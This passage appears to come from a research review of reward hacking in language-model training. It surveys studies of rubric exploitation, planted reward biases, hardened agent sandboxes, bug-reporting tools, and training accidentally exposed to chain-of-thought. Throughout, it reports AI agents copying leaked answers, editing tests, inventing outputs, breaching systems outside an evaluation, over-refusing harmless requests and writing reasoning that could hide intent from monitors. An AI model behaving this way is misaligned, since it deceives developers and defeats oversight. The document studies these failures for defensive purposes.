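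Two methods partly supply the missing measurements. CROME, published in 2026, trains a reward model on pairs that differ in a quality people care about or only in irrelevant ways. It raised the length-adjusted win rate from 52.4% to 59.9% after training. In a separate best-of-n test, it also increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 points, which is small compared with the gain. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives some preference pairs more weight than others when training the reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the method reduced the weight of pairs in which people preferred a long, helpful response to a short refusal. The reward model's accuracy on one set of easy safety comparisons fell by 44 points because it had begun to favour refusing harmless requests. No policy was trained on that reward, so it is unknown how many more refusals it would have produced.

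## Experiments with rewards built from a fixed list of criteria

A designer can remove a feature from a reward only after suspecting that a policy will exploit it. With a whitelist, the designer instead lists what the reward may count, and nothing else in the response should affect the score. A policy would then gain nothing from an invented quotation or a run of triple spaces, even if nobody had thought to forbid them.

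The most common form of whitelist is a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria for a prompt. A verifier, usually another language model, decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met. A designer can also build a whitelist inside a reward model using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands. People can often tell what a feature responds to, so a designer could in principle base the reward only on features they approve of.

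### Scoring one response

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

R = [Σ wₖgₖ + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ| .

Here gₖ is 1 if the verifier marks criterion k as true and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe things the response should do, and the second covers criteria with negative weights, which describe things it should avoid. The last sum covers all the criteria, so R lies between 0 and 1.

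Yang and colleagues print a real rubric for a question about the typical age range of children who get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The table below shows five of its 16 criteria in shortened form and adds a negative one. The weights are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is most common between ages 1 and 4 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the peak as ages 2 to 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
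| Links the risk to ligament laxity and skeletal development | 2 | No | Yes |
| Has a section titled "Upper Age Limit" | 2 | No | Yes |
| Contains the exact phrase "ligament laxity" | 1 | No | Yes |
| Makes a false medical claim | −3 | No | Yes |

The short answer gives both age ranges correctly in one sentence and scores (5 + 3 + 3)/16 = 0.69. The long answer contains everything on the list plus a false claim and scores 13/16 = 0.81. The verifier applied the criteria correctly, but the long answer scores higher because the list gives more weight to extra content than to the error.

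If the short answer also says that young children have loose ligaments, it meets only half of the third criterion, because it doesn't mention skeletal development. The score should stay at 0.69, but a lenient verifier gives credit anyway and raises it to 0.81. A better verifier can correct this kind of measurement error, but not errors caused by what the whitelist omits or underweights.

### Credit for criteria that the response does not meet

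To measure verifier failure, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same policy, the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with either a weak or a strong verifier. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model. They trained the policy with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric that the policy never saw. A reference panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same responses on the same rubrics, but its grades weren't used in training. On the policy's responses before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92% in both subjects.

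Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The panel judged that, by the end of training with the weak verifier, the policy's responses did not meet most of the newly rewarded criteria. In medicine, the share of newly rewarded criteria that the panel judged unmet also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

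This share could rise merely because real improvements become rarer, so a rise doesn't show that the responses got worse. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell back to 0.277. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. The second half of training with the weak verifier therefore undid some of the earlier gain, but the policy still met more of the criteria than it had at the start.

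Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the verifier treated something implied or missing as if the response had stated it. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistakes come from the task of checking rubrics and not from one model's blind spots. (Language models did the sorting, so some of the similarity may come from them.)

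The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders' judgments with those of medical and science experts on a separate set of responses. The strong verifier and the panel members agreed with the experts about equally well, with F1 scores of around 80 out of 100, while the weak verifier scored about 75. Some of the 15–28% that the panel rejected under the strong verifier may therefore be disagreements between equally good graders.

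A panel of three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when to stop training. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable each response became when they removed the rubric. As this difference shrinks, what the policy writes without the rubric becomes more like what it writes with it. Within each run, the measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak verifier, the training reward did not show when to stop, because it kept rising almost to the end.

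### A planted bias

In those runs, nobody knew beforehand which mistakes the verifier would make. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one deliberately. Their testbed, CHERRL, uses the reward

clean score + 0.5 × b .

One judge applied the rubric to produce the clean score. A second judge set b to 1 if the response contained a chosen feature unrelated to quality, and to 0 otherwise. The feature was certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise of the response itself, or a particular layout. The bonus was large, given that Wang and colleagues counted any clean score above 0.5 as success at the task.

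They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets with each of the four features, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following data and layout in the medical data, perhaps because the policy rarely produced these features there, leaving little to reinforce. The table gives the step at which exploitation began, defined by a widening gap between the two scores and a growing share of high-scoring responses that contained the feature. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps.

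| Dataset | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medicine | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

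Training without a planted feature raised the instruction-following score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the medical score from 42.8 to 47.4. Each of the six planted features led to a lower score than this clean training, and four led to a lower score than no training.

Features that tended to accompany good answers spread sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning reinforces such a feature along with the good answer, before the policy has discovered the bonus. This pattern is based on only six runs, though it also held when they changed the size of the bonus. Self-praise appeared last in both datasets and did the most damage, so a 400-step trial would have missed the worst exploit in each. Layout spread unusually slowly after it appeared. When Wang and colleagues asked the original model for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95%.

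The damage did not appear on every benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, the self-praising instruction-following policy scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge in that test also gives higher scores to self-praising answers.

CHERRL makes the bias unusually easy to exploit, and Wang and colleagues used it to test ways of detecting hacking rather than preventing it. Two monitors that examined training one step at a time missed three of the six cases. An agent that compared early responses with late ones found all six and estimated when each began to within 20 steps on average. The experiment also shows that a feature absent from a whitelist can still earn reward if the verifier is biased toward it.

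### What the list leaves out

The strong verifier in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment made fewer mistakes, but judges who didn't have the rubric still tended to prefer the original model to the one trained with it. The panel compared the two models' responses to 500 medical prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

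| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Conciseness fell furthest, and the average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

The contents of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things a response should contain, such as facts, disclaimers or formatting, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the policy went from meeting 28% of the first group of criteria to 43%, with the largest gain on safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%. On the second group, it fell from 52% to 50%. This is roughly what the theory of omitted attributes predicts, since a longer answer loses the policy almost no reward and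 may satisfy another criterion.

The policy also had to guess what each list contained. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed the original model the medical rubrics, it scored 0.75 with the panel. Training with the weak verifier, without showing the policy the rubrics, reached 0.38 at best. Much of this gap therefore came from not knowing what was on the list, rather than from not knowing medicine. A policy that cannot see the list has an incentive to mention everything that might be on it.

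Factual correctness fell for a similar reason. As responses to a prompt met more of the criteria for content, they contained more claims and more false claims. The proportion of false claims barely changed, so the policy wasn't learning to favor falsehoods.

The size of this effect is uncertain. When judging without a rubric, the judges had instructions to count false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes exactly the way the trained policy fails. No humans compared the answers, and each setting had only one training run. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which Mahmoud and colleagues point out, can't explain the smaller fall, because the policy never trained on them and the judges did not use them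 for these ratings.

The better verifier apparently did not push the policy into exploiting omissions instead. According to one of the judges, overall quality fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 under the weak verifier. Responses also grew less, by a factor of 2.8 rather than 4.1 in medicine. Measuring the listed items more accurately therefore reduced both failures, though the original model still won more comparisons in every run.

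Mahmoud and colleagues propose testing the obvious fix of listing more things that a response should avoid. However, a designer can list the facts an answer needs, but not every way it could mislead or wander off topic. Adding penalties again requires the designer to foresee each exploit, which the whitelist was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Dropping criteria at random

In Yang and colleagues' runs without an intervention, described at the start, a stronger judge's score fell while the training judge's score rose. Their remedy, rubric dropout, keeps the original rubrics but ignores a random 30–50% of each one's criteria when calculating the reward. The selection changes at every step, but all responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, since comparing them would otherwise be meaningless.

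On average, dropout does not change which response has the advantage. If each criterion has an independent chance f of removal, the expected advantage (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation) shrinks by a factor of 1 − f for every response. What differs is the noise, with a variance of

f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ² ,

where δₖ is the difference between the response's mark on criterion k and the group's average mark. Suppose one response is 4 points ahead of its group because of a single criterion, and another is 1 point ahead on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both have an expected lead of 2. The standard deviation is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second, so training receives a less reliable signal about an exploit that depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and not as an established mechanism. It also suggests a weakness, because a template that satisfies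 many generic criteria at once would produce little noise.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on prompts and rubrics from outside the training data. The table gives the stronger judge's average score, in percent, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model | Subject | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
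| 4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

No dropout setting in the table did worse than ordinary training, but nearly all of these results come from single runs. Yang and colleagues repeated only one, the 4B medical model with 50% dropout, and it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which wipes out the gain. The medical improvements are all about the size of this 3.1-point drop or smaller, so they could be chance. The largest model's gains of 6 to 7 points in science are harder to attribute to chance.

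Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the 8B model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The reward on the full training rubrics was about the same in both runs, so slower learning alone does not explain the difference. Dropout also reduced the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected, from 37% to 30%.

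Removing too many criteria made results worse than ordinary training. At 60% dropout, the 8B medical model scored 27.7, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered what makes an answer good. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most scored even lower, at 27.0, possibly because those are the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

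Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens dropout. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which removes the requirement 50% of the time. This variant scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model and subject. But the 2.8-point gain depends on the disappointing repeat run, and averaging both pairs of runs reduces it to less than 1.

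Dropout can weaken an exploit that depends on a listed criterion, but it can't penalize anything that no criterion covers. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge also graded with rubrics, so their results do not show whether a judge without a rubric would prefer the answers produced with dropout.

Neither they nor Mahmoud and colleagues trained a comparison policy on the same judge's overall rating of each response. Their experiments show that policies exploit rubrics, but not whether a rubric is easier or harder to exploit than an unrestricted judge.

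### Rewards built from internal features

A reward made from a model's internal features would need no verifier to read each criterion. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one called SARM. They took the internal activity halfway through a language model at the last token of the text, converted it into feature strengths z₁, z₂, … with a sparse autoencoder, and calculated the reward as

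r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … .

Only a small fraction of the feature strengths are above zero for any given response, so a designer can see which features produced the score. The weights come from training on about 80,000 pairs of responses that people or models had compared.

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, slightly above the 72.3 of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety-related feature, scores for good answers to safety questions rose and other scores hardly changed. But SARM counts every feature that proved useful in training, and nobody reduced these to an approved list. Zhang and colleagues also did not train a policy on SARM, so its accuracy has been tested only on a fixed set of responses.

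In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) used similar features to correct a model that scores each step of a mathematical solution. In one example, this model gave 0.973 to a step requiring a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. They labelled steps as hacked or normal and looked for features whose strength differed between the two groups. The corrected score is the average of the model's scores with the suspicious feature present and absent. If those scores are 0.9 and 0.3, the step gets 0.6 whether or not it has the feature. The correction led to more correct answers on two sets of maths problems. The scores only guided a search through candidate solutions from a frozen policy, so the policy could not adapt to the correction.

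Only Beigi, Jin and colleagues (*IR³*, 2026) trained policies on a reward with features removed. They started from a policy that had already learned to hack and reconstructed the reward it seemed to be pursuing by training a new reward model to tell the policy's responses from those of the original model. They then split the reconstructed reward into features and flagged any that contributed unusually strongly to known examples of hacking. IR³ can drop the flagged features from the reward or give them a negative weight.

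| Training | True reward | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 3.52 | 23.4% |
| Original reward with a stronger KL penalty | 3.78 | 18.2% |
| Flagged features dropped | 4.21 | 10.8% |
| Flagged features penalized | 4.38 | 8.2% |

(The true reward here is a known reward model, and the refusals come from a separate experiment on excessive caution.)

These are substantial improvements, but IR³ is closer to a blacklist, because the reward still counts every feature that nobody flagged. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploit. Beigi and colleagues measured each kind of hacking with its own metrics, so they might have missed an increase in refusals caused by a fix for long answers. They also trained with a KL penalty and report no results over the course of training. None of the three studies trained a policy on its restricted reward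 long and hard enough to see whether the true reward eventually falls.

Such a test matters because an approved feature can be as easy to satisfy superficially as an approved criterion. Zhang and colleagues describe one of SARM's positively weighted features as "ethical considerations", which a designer would probably approve. The sentences that activate it include a warning never to request sensitive information by email, but also an ordinary closing line inviting further questions. A policy could add such a line to every answer.

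## Restricted tools and environments: tests of released agents and reports from production

A model can satisfy an approved criterion superficially, but it cannot copy an answer file that is missing from its workspace. Restricting a model's actions also requires no access to its training. A company that uses another company's model cannot change the reward used to train it, but can decide which files and tools the model gets. Researchers can therefore test this restriction on released models.

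### Hardening an agent's workspace

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models technical jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. Each model worked as an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could run commands but not access the network. A grader outside the sandbox judged whether the agent had succeeded by recomputing the correct results, which gives a good measure of the true reward. Separately, a program searched the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, including reading answers from the grader's files, editing the scoring code and inventing the output of a skipped step. A run could count as both successful and exploitative.

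The ordinary workspace followed common practice, with scoring scripts and data about the task stored next to the input files. Thaman compared it with a hardened workspace that combined four measures, and also tested each measure alone.

| Measure | What it does | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% |
| Randomized outputs | Changes file names, or adds a code that must carry through every step | 5.2% |
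| Step verification | Recomputes intermediate results | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | Removes everything the task does not need | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries | Protects the scoring files and rejects malformed output | 3.8% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

The success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% before hardening to 82.8% after, so the agents had not needed the exploits. In one ordinary run, OpenAI's o3 model found a file of precomputed answers and copied from it. When the file was missing, o3 searched the log as intended and solved the task.

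The totals also show no sign of large-scale relocation, though the evidence is indirect. If agents had switched to another exploit whenever one was blocked, each measure alone would have achieved little, and all four together would have achieved more than the sum of their separate effects. The separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, but the combined reduction was only 5.7. Overlap between the measures could still hide some switching.

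The detection rules might also miss a new kind of exploit. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no exploits. With a sample that small, the true share of unflagged runs with exploits could be as high as about 6%, well above the 0.8% that remained after hardening.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat, and all 13 models cheated more often on them. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard tasks did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of the hard ones, though these two increases are too small to be significant separately. The results for hardening combine all tasks, so they do not show whether hardening works as well when tasks are difficult to do honestly.

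Hiding the grader's criteria may encourage reward hacking. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploitation rose sharply at a length of five. The fifth step is the first that agents cannot check themselves, because the grader uses hidden data. Thaman suggests that this makes shortcuts more attractive. If so, hiding a test to keep agents from copying its answers may lead them to invent more results, because they can no longer use the test to check honest work. This explanation is plausible but untested, since longer chains also differ in other ways.

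### A way to report a broken test

Hardening removes actions, but *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested the effect of adding one. The study used nine programming problems whose tests either rejected valid programs or contained wrong data. An agent could therefore fail with a correct program, or pass by editing the tests or writing the expected answers into its program. Gomez counted both ways of passing as reward hacking.

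Eight models attempted each problem five times under each of four conditions, for 360 attempts per condition. The agents had either no help, a tool for reporting faults to an independent authority, a written policy that prohibited both kinds of hack, or both the tool and the policy.

| Condition | Attempts with hacking | Answers written in | Tests edited | Hacks by the two Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
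| Neither | 85 (23.6%) | 50 | 35 | 36 |
| Reporting tool | 54 (15.0%) | 32 | 22 | 30 |
| Policy | 35 (9.7%) | 12 | 23 | 28 |
| Both | 19 (5.3%) | 4 | 15 | 19 |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped hacking, though with only 45 attempts per model in each condition, each one's true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Two Google Gemini models produced all the remaining hacks. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, hacked more often with only the tool (13 of 45 attempts, or 28.9%) or only the policy (14 of 45, or 31.1%) than with neither. These increases may be due to chance, but the average over the eight models would not have shown them either way.

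Neither kind of hack became more common overall. The agents also solved about as many problems as before, 52.5% compared with 50.6%, according to checks that did not rely on the faulty tests. Most of the remaining hacks were edits to the tests. Across the four conditions, 70 of the 95 attempts with edited tests also produced a correct program. Changing a faulty test to accept a correct program is less serious than faking an answer, but it can hide the fault from the developer.

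Agents filed a report in 16.4% of attempts when they had only the tool and in 26.4% when they also had the policy. Of the 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the fault. This restriction can therefore help the developer fix the reward itself.

Gomez acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effect of the tool's new action from that of the advice that came with it. The tool's instructions said that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests", which is itself a kind of policy. A brief instruction against hacking, with no tool or policy document, was less effective, reducing hacking only to 16.9%.

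The three OpenAI models made only one of the 95 edits to tests. They had no text editor, though they could still have changed files from the command line. The lack of an editor may have discouraged edits, or these models may be less inclined to make them.

The remedy also addresses hacking that faulty tests cause. On nine similar problems with sound tests, agents rarely hacked even without the tool or the policy. A reporting channel may help less on tasks like Thaman's hard ones, where the test is fair and the honest solution just takes a lot of work.

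Gomez connects the study to an intrusion in July 2026. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were given tasks that were impossible as configured. They looked for workarounds instead of reporting the faults, and eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns. The evaluation was supposed to confine the agents, so a restriction on actions also failed.

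### Patches while training continues

Thaman and Gomez tested finished models, whereas in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) kept closing exploits while a model trained. Their 30-billion-parameter model read the rules of a simulated institution and how it scored outcomes, then wrote a plan for getting a high score. Another language model identified the actions in the plan, applied fixed rules about their consequences and calculated the score.

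Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch (a new rule prohibiting the exploit) and added it to the prompt. Plans that broke a patch earned nothing. Those that complied earned 0.5, or 1 if they beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for their rank among the other plans. This reward pushed the model to keep looking for better plans after every patch.

Liu and colleagues based 32 of their institutions on real regulations from which they had removed later amendments. After ten rounds of training, the model had rediscovered the loopholes behind 61% of those amendments, on average. Making the penalties in the scoring rules up to 20 times as large delayed the first discovery but hardly changed the total number of discoveries. The team also tried several restrictions on training in three of the institutions. Adding a KL penalty and resetting the model's adapter every three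 rounds both made little difference.

The team then extended training to 100 rounds in five institutions.

| Institution | Loopholes found | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The patches limited what the model could gain, since no institution had its best score after round 50. But the model kept finding loopholes throughout the 100 rounds. Its later plans often reused an old exploit in a form that complied with the wording of the patches, which is relocation within a single exploit. Liu and colleagues give the drug-patent and credit-card institutions as examples, and explain that many patches prohibited the visible form of an exploit but did not prohibit the mechanism that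 made it profitable.

However, they do not count how often an old mechanism survived. Their scores measure only the proxy reward, and nobody measured whether the later plans served the purpose of the rules better or worse than the earlier ones. The pass rates are also hard to interpret, because a rate of 0% could mean either that the patches had blocked every exploit or that there were so many patches that even a harmless plan broke one. A language model wrote the patches, and a human regulator might have written better ones.

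These results are compatible with the success of hardening and reporting channels, because the experiments measured different things. Thaman and Gomez measured how often a fixed model uses the exploits it already tends to find. If an agent stumbles on a new exploit in one run, the next run starts from the same parameters and doesn't retain the discovery. During training, the exploit earns a reward, and the update makes the model more likely to use it again. If a hardened workspace still allows an exploit in 0.8% of runs, that may be acceptable for a finished model, but 25,000 training attempts would produce about 200 examples for the algorithm to reinforce.

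Liu and colleagues provide a partial comparison. Their model found the loopholes behind 61% of the real amendments with training, and 43% when it was given a growing list of patches but not trained. An untrained model that wrote all its plans in one batch, without any patches, reached 54%, so the patches may explain part of the gap. On invented institutions with planted loopholes, training did no better than the best search without training. Further training can therefore find exploits that a test of the finished model would miss, but it doesn't always.

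Training can also change how much weight a model gives to the grader. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes measuring this by training two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learns that graders prefer a certain programming style while the law requires another, and the second copy learns the reverse. If each copy writes in the style its graders prefer, the model follows graders over the law. OpenAI applied the test to several stages of an o3 training run and found that the model increasingly followed the grader. An unchanged environment that is safe for an early version of a model may therefore be less safe for a later one.

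### Leaked solutions at Xiaomi

Developers of large models have to restrict environments while training continues, and a few have described how they do it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports on two large models that Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, trained with reinforcement learning, mostly on programming tasks. In some of these tasks, the model had to repair a bug in public software that the maintainers had since fixed. The model sometimes found the published fix and used it instead of working out its own, so its program passed the tests even though it had not done the task.

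Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi trained the models on examples in which faulty reasoning of this kind was followed by a correction. It also removed traces of the solutions from the environments, including later versions of the code, and cut off network access. A separate "hack agent" then searched for remaining leaks and found many that neither the cleanup nor earlier training had revealed. Xiaomi closed those leaks and ran the agent again, and repeated both steps until the agent could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

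That process ended, but the patching in the simulated institutions did not. This may be because Xiaomi mostly removed the means of cheating, while Liu and colleagues added prohibitions whose wording a plan could follow while violating their intent. The hack agent may also have reached the limit of its ability, so Xiaomi kept auditing the models' work during training in case the changing policy found shortcuts the agent had missed. When a grading model confirmed that an attempt depended on a leaked answer, Xiaomi set the attempt's reward to zero, which corrects the reward rather than restricting what it can act on.

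Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both models. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be about 500 per step. The figure excludes hacks the auditors missed, which are a concern given the earlier experiments on penalties under partial detection.

Xiaomi reports no training run without the hardening, so we can't tell how much of the low rate is due to it. The corrected examples, the cleanup, the zero rewards and imperfect detection could each account for part of the rate. Separating the hardening's effect from theirs would require training the same starting model on the same tasks in the original environments, then auditing both models in the same way. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one, which helps explain why companies rarely run such comparisons at full scale.

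The company's grading model also ranks the programs that pass the tests and gives more credit to the better ones. The company made one comparison, in a smaller experiment, between runs with and without this ranking. Without it, the models increasingly wrote code that suppressed errors, relaxed checks or added speculative features that might help it pass, whereas with it they tended to make smaller changes that kept to the task. Removing leaked solutions does not prevent these workarounds, because the tests are as weak as before. The missing comparison would be needed to tell whether removing the solutions makes the workarounds more common.

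### Rewards that reached further than intended

A restriction can also fail because the effect of a reward spreads. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

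OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful style that applied only when the prompt asked for that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. As these mentions became more common in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by almost the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt.

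OpenAI had, in effect, restricted which episodes the reward could score, but every episode updated the same model. OpenAI believes the spread got worse because some answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning became examples for later supervised training, which made it more likely to produce the same words again. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality.

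The goblin habit is harmless, but the same kind of spread would undermine inoculation prompting, which depends on a habit staying tied to the instruction given during training. OpenAI's evidence is stronger than most production reports because the company tracked responses with and without the prompt in the same training run. But the evidence does not include a run without the reward, which would show how much of the habit had other causes.

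Adding a reward can unintentionally weaken an existing safeguard. OpenAI believes the reward from users' clicks helped to do this in the GPT-4o episode of 2025. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and the click reward scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If the click reward has a weight of 0.2, the honest answer still wins by 0.4. At a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, even though the main reward has not changed. Designers therefore have to recheck a restriction whenever the mix of rewards changes.

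A restriction fails most directly when it does not work as designed. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text for signs of cheating. They try to keep the reward from depending on the text, because training might otherwise teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behavior.

An error in this safeguard gave the reward access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of customers in April 2026. A critique by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, takes the figure from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed the reasoning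 in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.

Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have revealed the larger error, if the inspector knew what to look for. That error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance that 100 random samples would contain none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would miss an error affecting 0.01% of episodes about 99% of the time.

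Redwood Research also proposes an automatic test in which a developer changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its normal variation, it still depends on the reasoning. A developer could use the same test for any input the reward is supposed to ignore, such as length or formatting.

Nobody knows how much the error changed the model, because measuring that would require a second version trained without the error. Redwood Research suspects that other aspects of Anthropic's training did more than the error to make its models' written reasoning less revealing. In its risk report, Anthropic acknowledges errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judges that they pose no significant safety risk for a model this capable, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable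 ones.

The report describes a similar gap in Anthropic's control of training environments. Before training, the company checks them for exploits and for rewards that conflict with the prompt. These checks found many problems, which Anthropic fixed, but did not catch others before the model trained on them. Anthropic has not measured what share of the problems the checks catch.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

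Released models now differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers 20 models and reports the average share of runs in which each one cheated across 25 scenarios. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon is 8.0%. The other rates below come from InternetUA's coverage of the launch, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

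| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates. But the two Google models in the table are almost 55 points apart, so knowing the developer doesn't reliably predict how a particular model behaves.

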